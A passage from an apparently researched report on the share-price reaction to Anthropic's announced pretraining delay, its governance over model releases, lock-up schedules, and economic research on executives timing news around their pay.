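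The price then moved sharply in both directions. The first prices in the table below come from MarketWatch, and the low comes from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The November 27 close is calculated from the size of the next day's rise.

| When | Price |
|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 |
| Close, November 20 | $88.30 |
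| Lowest point the following week | $73.85 |
| Close, November 27 | about $91.88 |
| Opening, November 30 | $96.63 |
| Close, November 30 | $106.45 |

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Amodei wrote that the start had moved from November to January, mainly to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who stole a copy could run the model. Alignment is how well a model's behavior matches what people want from it. No incident prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

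Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic might extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### How unusual was the rise?

An event study estimates how much of a share price movement came from a piece of news. It compares the share's return that day with the return investors would have expected without the news. The difference is the abnormal return:

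AR = R − (α + β × M)

Here R is the share's return on the day, M is the market's return, α is the share's average return when the market is flat, and β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%. Researchers typically estimate α and β from several months of daily prices before the event.

Anthropic had traded for only six days before the announcement, so nobody could estimate α or β with any confidence. The simplest substitute is to assume that α is 0 and β is 1. Anthropic rose 15.86% on November 30, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). Under these assumptions, the abnormal return was 14.4%, or about $177 billion of market value.

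Other reasonable comparisons give very different answers.

| Comparison | Expected rise | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite, β = 1 | 1.5% | 14.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite, β = 2 | 2.9% | 13.0% |
| Alphabet | 7.4% | 8.5% |
| Average of four cybersecurity companies | 9.8% | 6.1% |

Alphabet is in some ways a better comparison than the index because it also develops AI models. But it owns part of Anthropic, so subtracting its rise removes some of the effect the study should measure. The cybersecurity companies, including Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, rose on a day when Reuters reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. If that report also raised Anthropic's share price, the last row removes some of the report's effect.

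A large abnormal return can also be ordinary for a volatile stock. Researchers with a long price history usually treat a movement of more than about two standard deviations as unlikely to be chance. With only five earlier daily returns, the same test requires about three standard deviations. Anthropic's price had fallen by about 6% over three days and then risen by 10.98% on Friday, November 27. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) links to coverage of that day. Those movements alone imply a standard deviation of at least 5.7%, so Monday's rise fell just short of the roughly 17% needed to pass the test.

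Failing the test means that a stock this volatile could have risen by 16% without any special news. The delay may still have affected the price.

The timing of the gain within the day also weakens the case that the delay caused it. Amodei's essay was out before trading began, and professional investors can read quickly, so much of its effect should have appeared in the opening price. The opening price reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) was about 5% above Friday's close, although Nolan put the early rise at roughly 7%. Using the 5% figure, about two-thirds of the day's gain came later. Investors may have needed time to absorb an essay of more than 4,000 words, or they may have been reacting to something else.

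Investors had several possible reasons to buy. Rumors had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown, but investors who believed them might have bought shares because the company's models seemed more powerful than expected. Bargain hunters had probably been buying too, since the price had climbed about 24% from its low before the announcement. The essay also proposed federal limits on the pace of AI development, which could benefit a company already ahead.

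### Was it the same delay?

Investors may already have known about the postponed training run. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), the disclosure was already in the October 26 filing, but Anthropic did not identify the model or say when the delay happened.

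The descriptions are similar enough that they could refer to one delay. Both describe a pretraining delay of more than a month and give the security of the weights as a reason. The dates suggest two separate delays, because Anthropic wrote about the first in the past tense in October, while the one Amodei announced began in November. He also gave alignment as a reason. But if Anthropic had decided by late October to move a November training run to January, it could accurately have written that it had delayed the run. Neither Anthropic nor Amodei appears to have said publicly whether the two descriptions refer to the same delay.

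The answer matters because share prices respond only to the part of the news that investors didn't expect. If a delay is worth V to shareholders, and they already think it has a probability p, then

price reaction = (1 − p) × V

If the two delays are the same, anyone who had read the prospectus carefully would have put the probability of the delay, p, close to 1, and the delay should have moved the price very little. If they are different, investors had still learned in October that Anthropic was willing to postpone a training run for security. If p was 50%, the price would have moved by half of what investors thought the second delay was worth.

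### What the delay cost

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the next model would raise revenue by 30% (an invented figure), delaying its launch by the full six weeks would lose Anthropic about $2.3 billion in sales, less than 0.2% of its market value before the announcement.

The cost of the delay is too small for an event study to detect in a stock that moves by several percent a day. Even investors who thought the delay was a complete waste of money would have had little reason to sell, so the rise in price doesn't show that investors approved of the delay.

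The delay also protected the value of shareholders' investment. A rival with stolen weights would get the product without paying to train it, and customers will pay more for a model that reliably follows instructions. Investors could therefore welcome better security and alignment even if they didn't care about harm to anyone else. The pause on general releases is a better test of whether they value caution, because it holds back products that Anthropic could sell. But Anthropic announced both measures on the same day, so their effects on the share price can't be separated.

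Anthropic may not have given up much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time and computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Anthropic's staffing decisions are better evidence that it was serious. Nolan reported that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. The company would be unlikely to move that many people just to disguise a normal gap between training runs.

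The pretraining delay may have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thought this was slightly too low. Most of the work that leads to more capable models is research, which continues during the delay.

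Anthropic's other experiment, which may matter more, is a plan to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help develop later ones. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept this up during a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The paper explains that researchers would meanwhile keep working with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

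These forecasts depend on a speculative model of how AI will speed up its own development. They also predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive, whereas Anthropic's stated aim was to be better prepared for them. In the decision rule from the first section, the benefit of waiting is Δp, the reduction in the chance of serious harm. Six weeks of security work could reduce the chance of theft considerably even if the next model arrives only a few days later than it otherwise would have, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it did.

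### Racing to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented a theory of why caution can benefit a company, which he called a "Race to the Top." In hiring, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to explain why to the companies they turned down. He wrote that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thought customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

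If he is right, responsible companies get better staff and more customers, and rivals have to copy them. Under the decision rule, caution would then increase revenue. One possible example is the restricted release of Claude Mythos, which appealed to corporate security chiefs.

Amodei acknowledged that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks Anthropic's standards are still far too low. In his view, a race gains little by bringing other companies up to those standards while everyone moves faster toward superintelligence. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

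His reading of the S-1 in October was more pessimistic. He concluded that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay for safety and would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic then postponed a training run without waiting for anyone else. This counts against his prediction, though a six-week delay is much less than the industry-wide slowdown he was discussing.

Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The waiting period is therefore a more direct test of Anthropic's commitment than the training delay. A 14-day wait slightly slows the process investors are relying on, but the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants lawmakers to require would slow it much more. Anthropic has not promised to adopt the longer wait voluntarily.

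Critics inside and outside Anthropic doubt that it will stay cautious as a public company. On the first day of trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. Days earlier, according to Nolan, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the IPO to put increasing pressure on the company's unusual governance.

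The timing of the listing partly supports the critics. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic filed to go public in October and listed in November. It postponed a training run but not the IPO, an omission Karpf had criticized. Anthropic could reply that selling shares doesn't make a model more dangerous, and that the money makes later delays easier to afford. But going public also added many shareholders who will want an explanation when a delay postpones revenue.

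The order of events doesn't suggest that Anthropic expected investors to reward the delay. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that each founder sold about $280 million of stock in the IPO. If the founders had expected news of the delay to raise the share price by 16%, they would have had a financial reason to announce it before the IPO.

### Who can stop a release

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team analyzes whether the model could help cyberattackers. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) examines who makes the decision after this analysis. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary safety policy that Karnofsky helped design, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the plan for the model are adequate.

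Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' systems already posing similar risks. This is stricter than OpenAI's clause on careless rivals, which leaves the decision to the company's leaders under the supervision of a board committee. OpenAI's arrangement is stronger in other respects. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, while Sharma describes the equivalent committee at Anthropic as helping to oversee safety and security.

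The trust is the main check on the founders. It chooses four of the seven directors and can stop company decisions, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Its special class of shares pays nothing, so the trust doesn't benefit from a high share price.

| Who | Power over a release | Financial stake |
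|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide whether the risk assessment and release plan are adequate | Amodei, like each founder, owns about 240 million shares |
| Board of directors | Can overrule management, and must approve some risk reports | The founders on the board own shares, and other directors probably do too |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors, and must approve some risk reports | None intended for the trustees |
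| Founders' holding company | Casts 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, but doesn't elect the trust's directors | The founders' votes come from a share that pays nothing, but they own other shares |
| Outside shareholders | Vote on general matters, where the founders can outvote them | Gain or lose with the share price |

The trust has a majority on the board only if it fills all four of its seats. In early October it had filled three, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The six directors could therefore have split evenly, and the chief executive would have broken the tie. If the trust is slow to replace a director, it can lose its majority during a dispute over a release, when that majority matters.

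Independent trustees can also choose directors who have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's plans for early share sales included directors who aren't founders, which suggests that at least some of them own stock. Directors who own stock may be willing to accept a lower share price for the sake of safety, but unlike the trustees, they have a financial stake in the decision.

Shareholders will find it hard to enforce the trust's duties in court. Sharma reports that to sue, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of a defined pool of voting shares for a year, and must keep them until the lawsuit ends. If Anthropic's 7.73 billion Class A shares make up nearly all of that pool, 10% would cost about $82 billion at the November 30 price. Someone who first bought shares in the IPO couldn't sue before November 2027.

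That threshold helps safety by preventing impatient investors from using the trust's rules to attack a decision to wait, but it also prevents ordinary shareholders from using them to challenge a reckless release. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can each enforce the agreement, so outsiders have to rely on one of them to act.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects. This gives them a defense if a shareholder objects to an expensive delay. The duty doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, so the directors may be cautious but don't have to be.

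### A missed revenue target

Sharma suggests testing a company's safety commitments by imagining a 90-day delay that causes it to miss its revenue target. The test covers whether someone has the authority to impose the delay, whether the company can afford it, and what happens if management ignores the rules.

Anthropic could afford one such delay. It had about $131 billion on hand before the IPO, according to Mowshowitz. If the delay reduced a quarter's revenue by 20% (an invented figure), the company would lose $3.4 billion. It might also have to wait for Google's $30 billion of conditional funding. Even if Google withheld all of it, the combined shortfall would be about 25% of Anthropic's cash before the IPO.

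Several long delays would be harder for Anthropic. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, about twelve times its revenue at the third-quarter rate. It made those commitments expecting rapid growth, and a company that repeatedly misses its targets may struggle to borrow or sell shares on good terms.

Each founder would also lose about $2.6 billion on paper if the miss lowered the share price by 10%. But they would lose heavily too if a rushed model caused an accident, and most have far more money than they could spend. A senior employee about to sell shares for the first time might mind a 10% fall much more.

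The structure looks weakest on who has the authority to delay a launch. If the safety staff wanted another three months and Amodei wanted to launch, the published policy wouldn't require approval from the board or the trust, as long as he and the Responsible Scaling Officer considered the risk assessment adequate and their argument didn't rely on rivals' risks. The board could still order him to wait. If it refused to, the trust could replace the directors it appointed, but that would probably take longer than a launch. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees might also be able to overrule the trust.

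The November delay doesn't test any of this because Amodei, the chief executive, wanted it. It does show that Anthropic's management was willing to postpone a training run while its shares were trading close to the IPO price. A much better test would be if the board or trust forced Amodei to delay a model he wanted to release, and Anthropic then missed a target it had given investors.

Sharma's third question is what happens when managers bypass the rules, and it has no good public answer yet. He recommends that before a release goes ahead, companies record who overrode a safeguard and why. Such a record would also help outsiders find out whether financial stakes had influenced the decision, which remains uncertain in the OpenAI and Google cases.

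### The lock-up calendar

Most people at Anthropic could not sell all their shares on November 19. Lock-up agreements cover about 15.5 billion shares, including shares not yet issued, such as those employees can get by exercising options. MarketWatch listed the main dates when holders may start selling.

| Date | Shares newly eligible for sale | Value at $106.45 |
|---|---|---|
| First trading day | Up to 315 million | $34 billion |
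| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million | $32 billion |
| January 5, 2027 | Up to 303 million | $32 billion |
| January 19, 2027 | Up to 353 million | $38 billion |
| February 2, 2027 | Up to 353 million | $38 billion |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | Up to 1.7 billion | $181 billion |

The remaining shares become eligible for sale in further stages, roughly every two weeks after each set of results. Some of the shares in the table belong to investors and business partners, but employees also have a large stake. Only staff, former staff, consultants and non-founder directors could sell on the first day, and EconoTimes reported a cap of 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. If 315 million was that 10%, the group held about 3.2 billion shares and options, and a 1% change in the share price would be worth more than $3 billion to them.

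Companies have good reason to let insiders sell shares after reporting results, because buyers then have recent figures and insiders have less private information. But the schedule also gives employees an interest in good news coming out just before each selling date and bad news after it. Researchers have found such timing at other companies.

Consider an invented employee with 20,000 Anthropic shares who plans to sell them all after the annual results. A successful launch would raise the share price by 5%, and the company could hold it either a week before that date or two weeks after. The earlier launch is worth about $106,000 to the employee:

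20,000 × $106.45 × 0.05 = $106,450

Suppose that the extra three weeks of testing would avoid $50 million of expected harm, and that the company would bear 40% of it, as in the first section's example. The employee owns about 0.00015% of the company, so their share of that loss is about $30. They still have a financial reason to prefer the earlier launch, though conscience, professional pride or fear of dismissal may outweigh it. The same motive applies to smaller decisions, such as whether to report a fault before the sale or a week later.

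An employee who plans to keep their shares gains almost nothing from an earlier launch, because they will still own the shares after a later one. Only shares that an employee plans to sell on a particular date create a reason to hurry. Anthropic's long series of release dates helps because the largest listed release covers about 11% of the locked-up shares, so employees who want to sell everything will usually have to do it in several stages. The disadvantage is that for most of the year, another release date is only a few weeks away.

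Most employees also can't choose a launch date, so the planned sales that matter are those of the people who can, or who decide which faults are serious enough to report. Anthropic could reduce the problem by having these people commit to a selling schedule months in advance, before they know which launches will fall near the sale dates. They would still want a high price on those dates, but they could no longer wait for a launch and then decide to sell.

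Anthropic announced the delay 15 days before the December 15 lock-up release, when 303 million shares could become eligible for sale. The share price rose $14.57 on the day of the announcement, adding about $4.4 billion to the value of those shares. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose the date for that reason, and the founders, who face lock-ups of up to a year, had less to gain from a brief rise than most of their staff.

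## Company news timed to executives' pay

Anthropic's lock-up dates give its staff a reason to want good news just before they can sell. Little research covers such dates at AI companies, but economists have studied thousands of other companies whose chief executives were about to receive or sell shares. Executives seem to time news to suit themselves, though usually for small gains. Many also admit they would delay a worthwhile project to meet a profit target, which is closer to a safety decision than timing news is.

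### News and option grants

A company usually sets an option's fixed price, called the exercise price, at the market price on the day of the grant. An executive about to receive options therefore wants a low share price that day and a higher one afterward. If the company knows the date in advance, it can announce bad news before the grant and hold good news until after it.

David Aboody and Ron Kasznik (2000) looked for this pattern around 2,039 option grants that 572 companies made to their chief executives on regular annual dates between 1992 and 1996. Share prices rose almost 2% more than expected in the 30 days after the grants. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (1999), which described the research, a one-dollar cut in the exercise price was worth $44,200 for an average grant of 65,000 options. That is 68 cents per option rather than a full dollar, presumably because some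 options never pay off.

Share prices are only indirect evidence of what companies announced. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) reports that the direct test was much smaller, using 70 earnings forecasts. Executives who received options just before an earnings announcement were more likely to issue a pessimistic forecast than those who received them just after one.

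Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, proposed a simpler explanation for unusual prices around option grants: some companies backdated the grants, choosing a past date when their share price was low. Lie (2004), in *On the timing of CEO stock option awards*, studied 5,977 grants from 1992 to 2002. Around the 1,668 that clearly followed no annual schedule, share prices fell about 3% relative to expectations in the 30 days before the grant and rose almost 4% in the 30 days after it. Part of this pattern came from movements in the whole market, which few executives could have predicted but companies could exploit by backdating.

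Lie acknowledged that some insiders might be able to forecast the market, and that his method couldn't identify which companies had backdated grants. He also had to infer the grant dates by matching exercise prices to closing prices, which worked for only about half of the grants.

A change in the law then allowed a better test. Before August 29, 2002, executives often didn't have to report a grant until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year. From that date they had to report it within two business days, which left little time to backdate it to a day with a lower share price. *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (Heron and Lie, 2006) compared unscheduled grants before and after the change. The table gives share price movements beyond what movements in the overall market would explain.

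| Grants to chief executives | 30 days before the grant | 30 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Larger companies, January 2000 to August 2002 | −5.6% | +3.7% |
| Larger companies, August 2002 to November 2004 | −1.0% | +1.0% |
| Smaller companies, August 2002 to November 2004 | −1.8% | +3.9% |

The pattern disappeared when executives reported a grant within one day, and was strongest when they missed the deadline, as about a fifth of them did. Public anger over the Enron and WorldCom scandals can't easily explain this difference between late and prompt reports, though it might have made all executives more careful in those years. The large rise at smaller companies is harder to interpret, because Heron and Lie had no earlier figures for them.

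These results also weaken the evidence from Aboody and Kasznik, who counted a grant as scheduled if it fell within a week of the previous year's date. That left a two-week window for backdating. When Lie narrowed the window to one day on either side, he could no longer detect the price pattern around scheduled grants. But a 2018 study by Daines, McQueen and Schonlau, which Edmans and colleagues describe, found that companies gave more pessimistic earnings guidance before scheduled grants and more optimistic guidance after them. Some executives probably time news around their option grants, but backdating explains most of the price pattern that first attracted attention.

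### Good news when shares vest

Executives want a high share price on the day they sell shares and a low one on the day they receive options. Showing that companies release more good news when their executives sell doesn't prove that they time the news to the sales, because the good news may have prompted the executives to sell.

Edmans and colleagues avoided this problem by using the months when shares and options were due to vest. Boards had set those months about three years earlier on average, when they could hardly have known what the company's news would be. Vesting is a good predictor of selling, since chief executives sold in 57% of the months when they had shares vesting.

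The study used 337,547 news items that companies released themselves. Edmans and colleagues separated items whose timing a company can choose, such as product announcements and conferences, from those with a more or less fixed date, such as earnings reports. In vesting months, when the chief executive was expected to sell shares, companies released 0.57 more items with flexible timing, an increase of 20%. The extra items were positive, and companies released fewer than usual in the months just before and after. The number of fixed-date items didn't change. Companies therefore seem to have delayed some good news and brought some forward so that it came out in the vesting month.

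One such news item in a vesting month raised the share price by about 0.40% over 16 days and 0.25% over 31 days, so part of the gain soon faded. When a company released news close to a vesting date, the chief executive's first sale typically came five days later. The average chief executive has $5.26 million of equity vesting in a year, so a 0.40% rise is worth $21,040. Edmans and colleagues don't consider this a major conflict between executives and shareholders. They think the greater harm may fall on people who made decisions while the company was holding news back.

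Companies' own calendars could explain some of the result. If a company grants shares every March and also holds its product conference every March, it will release more news in vesting months without anyone timing the news to the vesting. The main analysis adjusts for months that are busy at all companies, but not for each company's own yearly schedule.

*Voluntary disclosures and the exercise of CEO stock options* found a similar pattern when chief executives used their options to buy shares. Companies announced more good news beforehand if the executive then sold the shares, and more bad news if the executive kept them. A low share price on the purchase date can reduce the tax an executive owes, which gives executives who keep their shares a reason to want bad news. Executives choose when to use their options, so they may sometimes have been reacting to the news, but that wouldn't easily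 explain why those who kept their shares tended to buy after bad news. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that also shortened the reporting deadline for option grants, reduced this behavior but didn't end it.

### What executives would give up

Moving an announcement by a few weeks costs a company very little. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 in depth for *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. Of those surveyed, 78% said they would accept a real cost to the company, giving up some long-term value to make profits smoother from year to year.

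The executives also considered a quarter in which profit looked likely to miss its target. To avoid missing it, 80% would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. At technology companies, 72% would delay one.

Another question described a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%, so the project was worth doing. Analysts expected the company to earn $1.90 a share. On average, executives put the chance that the company would go ahead at 80% if it could still report $1.90, and at 59% if the project would reduce profit to $1.80. The project was equally good in both cases, so the drop of 21 percentage points came from the prospect of missing the analysts' forecast.

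Among executives' reasons for meeting profit targets, 86% wanted credibility with investors and 77% mentioned managers' reputations outside the company, while only 40% agreed that it helped employees earn bonuses. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Executives may not want to admit that they act for a bonus, but if their answers are honest, removing bonuses for speed would leave much of the pressure in place.

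Only about 10% of the people approached answered, and they may not be typical. They also described what they would do, which isn't always what people do. Graham and colleagues suspect that the true figures are higher, because few people like to admit to damaging their own company. The figures are evidence that this behavior was common and respectable among finance executives, but they aren't a reliable measure of how often it happened.

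### Why investors' suspicion doesn't stop it

Investors know that managers do this and can allow for it when they read a company's results. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed why managers continue even if nobody is fooled.

In Stein's model, part of a company's profit will last and part is temporary, and investors can't tell which is which. A good year therefore makes them somewhat more optimistic about every later year. If α, the weight they give to current profit, is 0.1, an extra $10 million this year adds $1 million to their forecast for each later year.

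A manager can raise this year's profit by an amount b, for example by spending less on looking after customers. Next year's profit then falls by a larger amount, c(b). Investors can't see b. Each year the manager sells a fraction π of their shares and keeps the rest, and investors require a return of r. The manager keeps moving profit forward until

c′(b) = (1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + π × α / r)

Here c′(b) is the cost next year of the last dollar moved into this year. If the manager sells no shares, π is 0 and the right-hand side is 1 + r, so the manager never gains by moving profit forward at a loss. Managers inflate current profit more if they plan to sell more shares or if investors give that profit more weight.

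In an invented example, a company would naturally earn $100 million a year and pays all its profit to shareholders. If r is 10%, α is 0.1 and π is 20%, the right-hand side is 1.65. The cost, in millions of dollars, is c(b) = 1.1b + 0.0275b². The manager then does best by moving $10 million forward, at a cost of $13.75 million next year.

At first, investors suspect nothing. When the manager reports a profit of $110 million, investors raise their forecast for every later year by $1 million and value the company at $10 million more. If the manager owns 1% of the company, they receive an extra $100,000 from this year's profit and an extra $20,000 for the shares they sell. Next year's loss costs the manager $100,000 in today's money on the shares they keep, which leaves a net gain of $20,000. The company has given up $12.5 million in today's money to gain $10 million this year.

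Investors then learn to expect this. Each year the company gains $10 million at the next year's expense and loses $13.75 million because it did the same the year before, so it reports $96.25 million instead of the $100 million it could earn. Investors add back the $3.75 million difference, so the manager no longer fools anyone.

If the manager stops inflating profit, the company still bears the cost of last year's boost but doesn't get the usual $10 million boost this year, so it reports a profit of $86.25 million. Investors assume the manager has inflated profit as usual, so they add back $3.75 million, conclude that the business can now earn only $90 million, and value the company at $10 million less. The manager loses $120,000 this year and saves $100,000 next year. Stopping would be good for the company, but it would cost the manager $20,000.

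Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Investors would not believe a manager who promised to stop, because their trust would give the manager a reason to break the promise.

The model works only if investors can't see what the manager has cut, so Stein expected managers to spare spending that appears clearly in the accounts, such as a new factory. The survey only partly fits this prediction, because executives were willing to cut research spending even though it often has its own line in the accounts.

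*The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) offers a newer theory, in which investors can learn more from such cuts. Managers know whether a bad shock to their company will last, and those whose troubles are temporary cut investment to raise profit and show that their company is strong. The strongest companies don't need to, because investors already know they are strong. If the theory is right, a cut in investment is partly a costly but truthful signal, and a leading company can more easily do without it.

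### From profits to model releases

AI companies resemble Stein's company in one important way. Investors can see when a model comes out, but not how thoroughly the company tested it. If investors expect every developer to trim its testing a little, a developer that doesn't may look slow. Announcing a delay and the reason for it, as Anthropic did in November, should make investors less likely to mistake caution for technical trouble.

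The pressure would also be strong at a company that often needs new money. Stein noted that it can arise even if managers don't sell their own shares, because a company that has to issue shares also depends on today's price. This describes OpenAI better than a company with large cash reserves. But Stein expected start-ups to feel less pressure over current profit, since their value depends on products that don't exist yet. At an AI company, a new model may be a better guide to the future than this quarter's profit, so the pressure would affect the release date instead.

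The research on news timing applies less well to AI safety decisions. Product announcements were among the items that companies moved into vesting months, and AI companies can choose their launch dates just as freely. But announcing a product early doesn't make it more dangerous unless the release also moves forward, which can mean less testing. A company could announce a model early and release it later, which might satisfy people who want to sell shares without reducing testing time. Some companies in the vesting study also delayed good news, and an AI company that held back a finished model until its executives could sell shares would, if anything, have more time to test it.

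The measured gains are also smaller than the one in the lock-up example, where a launch raised the price by 5% and an employee with 20,000 Anthropic shares gained about $106,000. The average rise for a news item in a vesting month was 0.40%, which would be worth about $8,500 to that employee. A major model would probably move the price more than an average announcement does, but many smaller releases would not.

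Bad news matters more for safety, but the evidence on it is mixed. Edmans and colleagues found no drop in negative news in vesting months. However, they could count only published news, so their data would miss any fault a company never disclosed. Some executives in the survey said they released bad news early to build trust and avoid lawsuits, but poorly performing companies were more likely to delay it.

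Studies of what companies do are more relevant to a shortened safety test than studies of what they announce. Edmans and colleagues cite a study by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017), which found that investment grew more slowly when more of an executive's equity was vesting. Research on profit targets and workplace injuries is a closer guide to cuts in safety work than research on investment is.

### Prompt reporting and trading plans

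The two-day deadline for option grants worked well because backdating depends on choosing a date in secret. A similar change for gifts of shares seems to have worked too. Executives who give shares away can get a larger tax deduction if the price is high on the day of the gift, and they could once report gifts long afterward. *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) found that share prices used to fall after the reported date of a gift, but stopped falling once insiders had to report gifts promptly. The reform may also have had a side effect, as *Insider Reporting of Gifts* (2026) describes a study in which companies whose insiders had often made gifts on high-price days cut research spending afterward.

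Prompt reporting is less useful for a model launch, because the launch date is public anyway. Trading plans instead let insiders arrange sales in advance. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b5-1, in force since 2000, those sales can go ahead even if the insider later learns something important that the public doesn't know. Some insiders abused this by adopting a plan shortly before bad news, or by keeping several plans and canceling the ones they didn't like. *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading* (Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten, 2025) linked 158,000 sales by executives to the dates of their plans and found substantial abnormal returns on trades that used such loopholes.

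The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022. Directors and officers must now wait at least 90 days between adopting a plan and selling under it, and must certify when they adopt it that they have no inside information. The rule now also restricts multiple plans and plans for a single sale, as Romero explains in *Change of Plans*. Companies must disclose when insiders adopt or end a plan.

Kim and colleagues found that the share of plan sales made within 90 days of the plan's adoption fell from 31.1% to 1.7%, which mostly shows that people obeyed the rule. After the reform, prices also fell less following insiders' planned sales, and insiders became less likely to sell under a plan just before disappointing earnings. These changes are better evidence that the rule worked.

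Insiders can still time their sales by selling outside a trading plan or by cancelling one. Only about half of insider sales take place under a plan, and insiders who had probably abused plans continued to make well-timed sales outside them. Share prices tended to rise after a cancellation, which suggests that some insiders stopped selling because they expected good news.

The SEC's new rule may not explain all of the improvement. *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform* (Honigsberg and Jackson, 2026) points out that lawyers had been urging companies to tighten their own trading policies since 2020. Many companies already required legal approval for plans and banned trading at certain times of the quarter. A comparison of sales before and after 2022 can't easily separate the effects of these policies from those of the new rule. If company policies caused much of the improvement, an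 AI company could get some of the benefit by adopting strict ones itself, including for tender offers before it goes public.

Economists disagree about how much the reform harmed market efficiency, but the harm seems modest. Kim and colleagues found that prices became slightly less efficient at the most affected companies, perhaps because insiders' sales had carried useful information. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Stricter Insider Selling Policies Impede Market Efficiency and Hurt Innocent Players?* (2025) reports that the reform didn't necessarily make markets less efficient, and that outside investors searched the affected companies' filings more often afterward.

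For AI releases, the bigger problem is that insiders can still time a launch around the sale dates fixed by a trading plan, much as companies timed news around vesting dates. The amended rule requires insiders to act in good faith for as long as a plan lasts. That should forbid moving a launch to suit the plan, but it would be difficult to prove why a company chose a launch date.

Spreading sales out would do more to remove the motive. Suppose the employee with 20,000 shares sold them in equal weekly amounts over a year instead of all at once. Launching three weeks earlier would then raise the price of only three weekly sales, or about 1,150 shares. With the same 5% rise, the gain would fall from about $106,000 to about $6,100.

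## Deadlines, targets and safety in medicine, workplaces and aviation

The studies of executives' pay track announcements and share prices, so they can't show whether anyone came to harm. Other researchers have counted harm where people worked under pressure of time or money, in government agencies that approve new drugs and in companies with a profit forecast to meet. For the Boeing 737 MAX, congressional investigators obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, its regulator and others. The records show in detail how people made decisions that contributed to two crashes.

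### Drug reviews before a deadline

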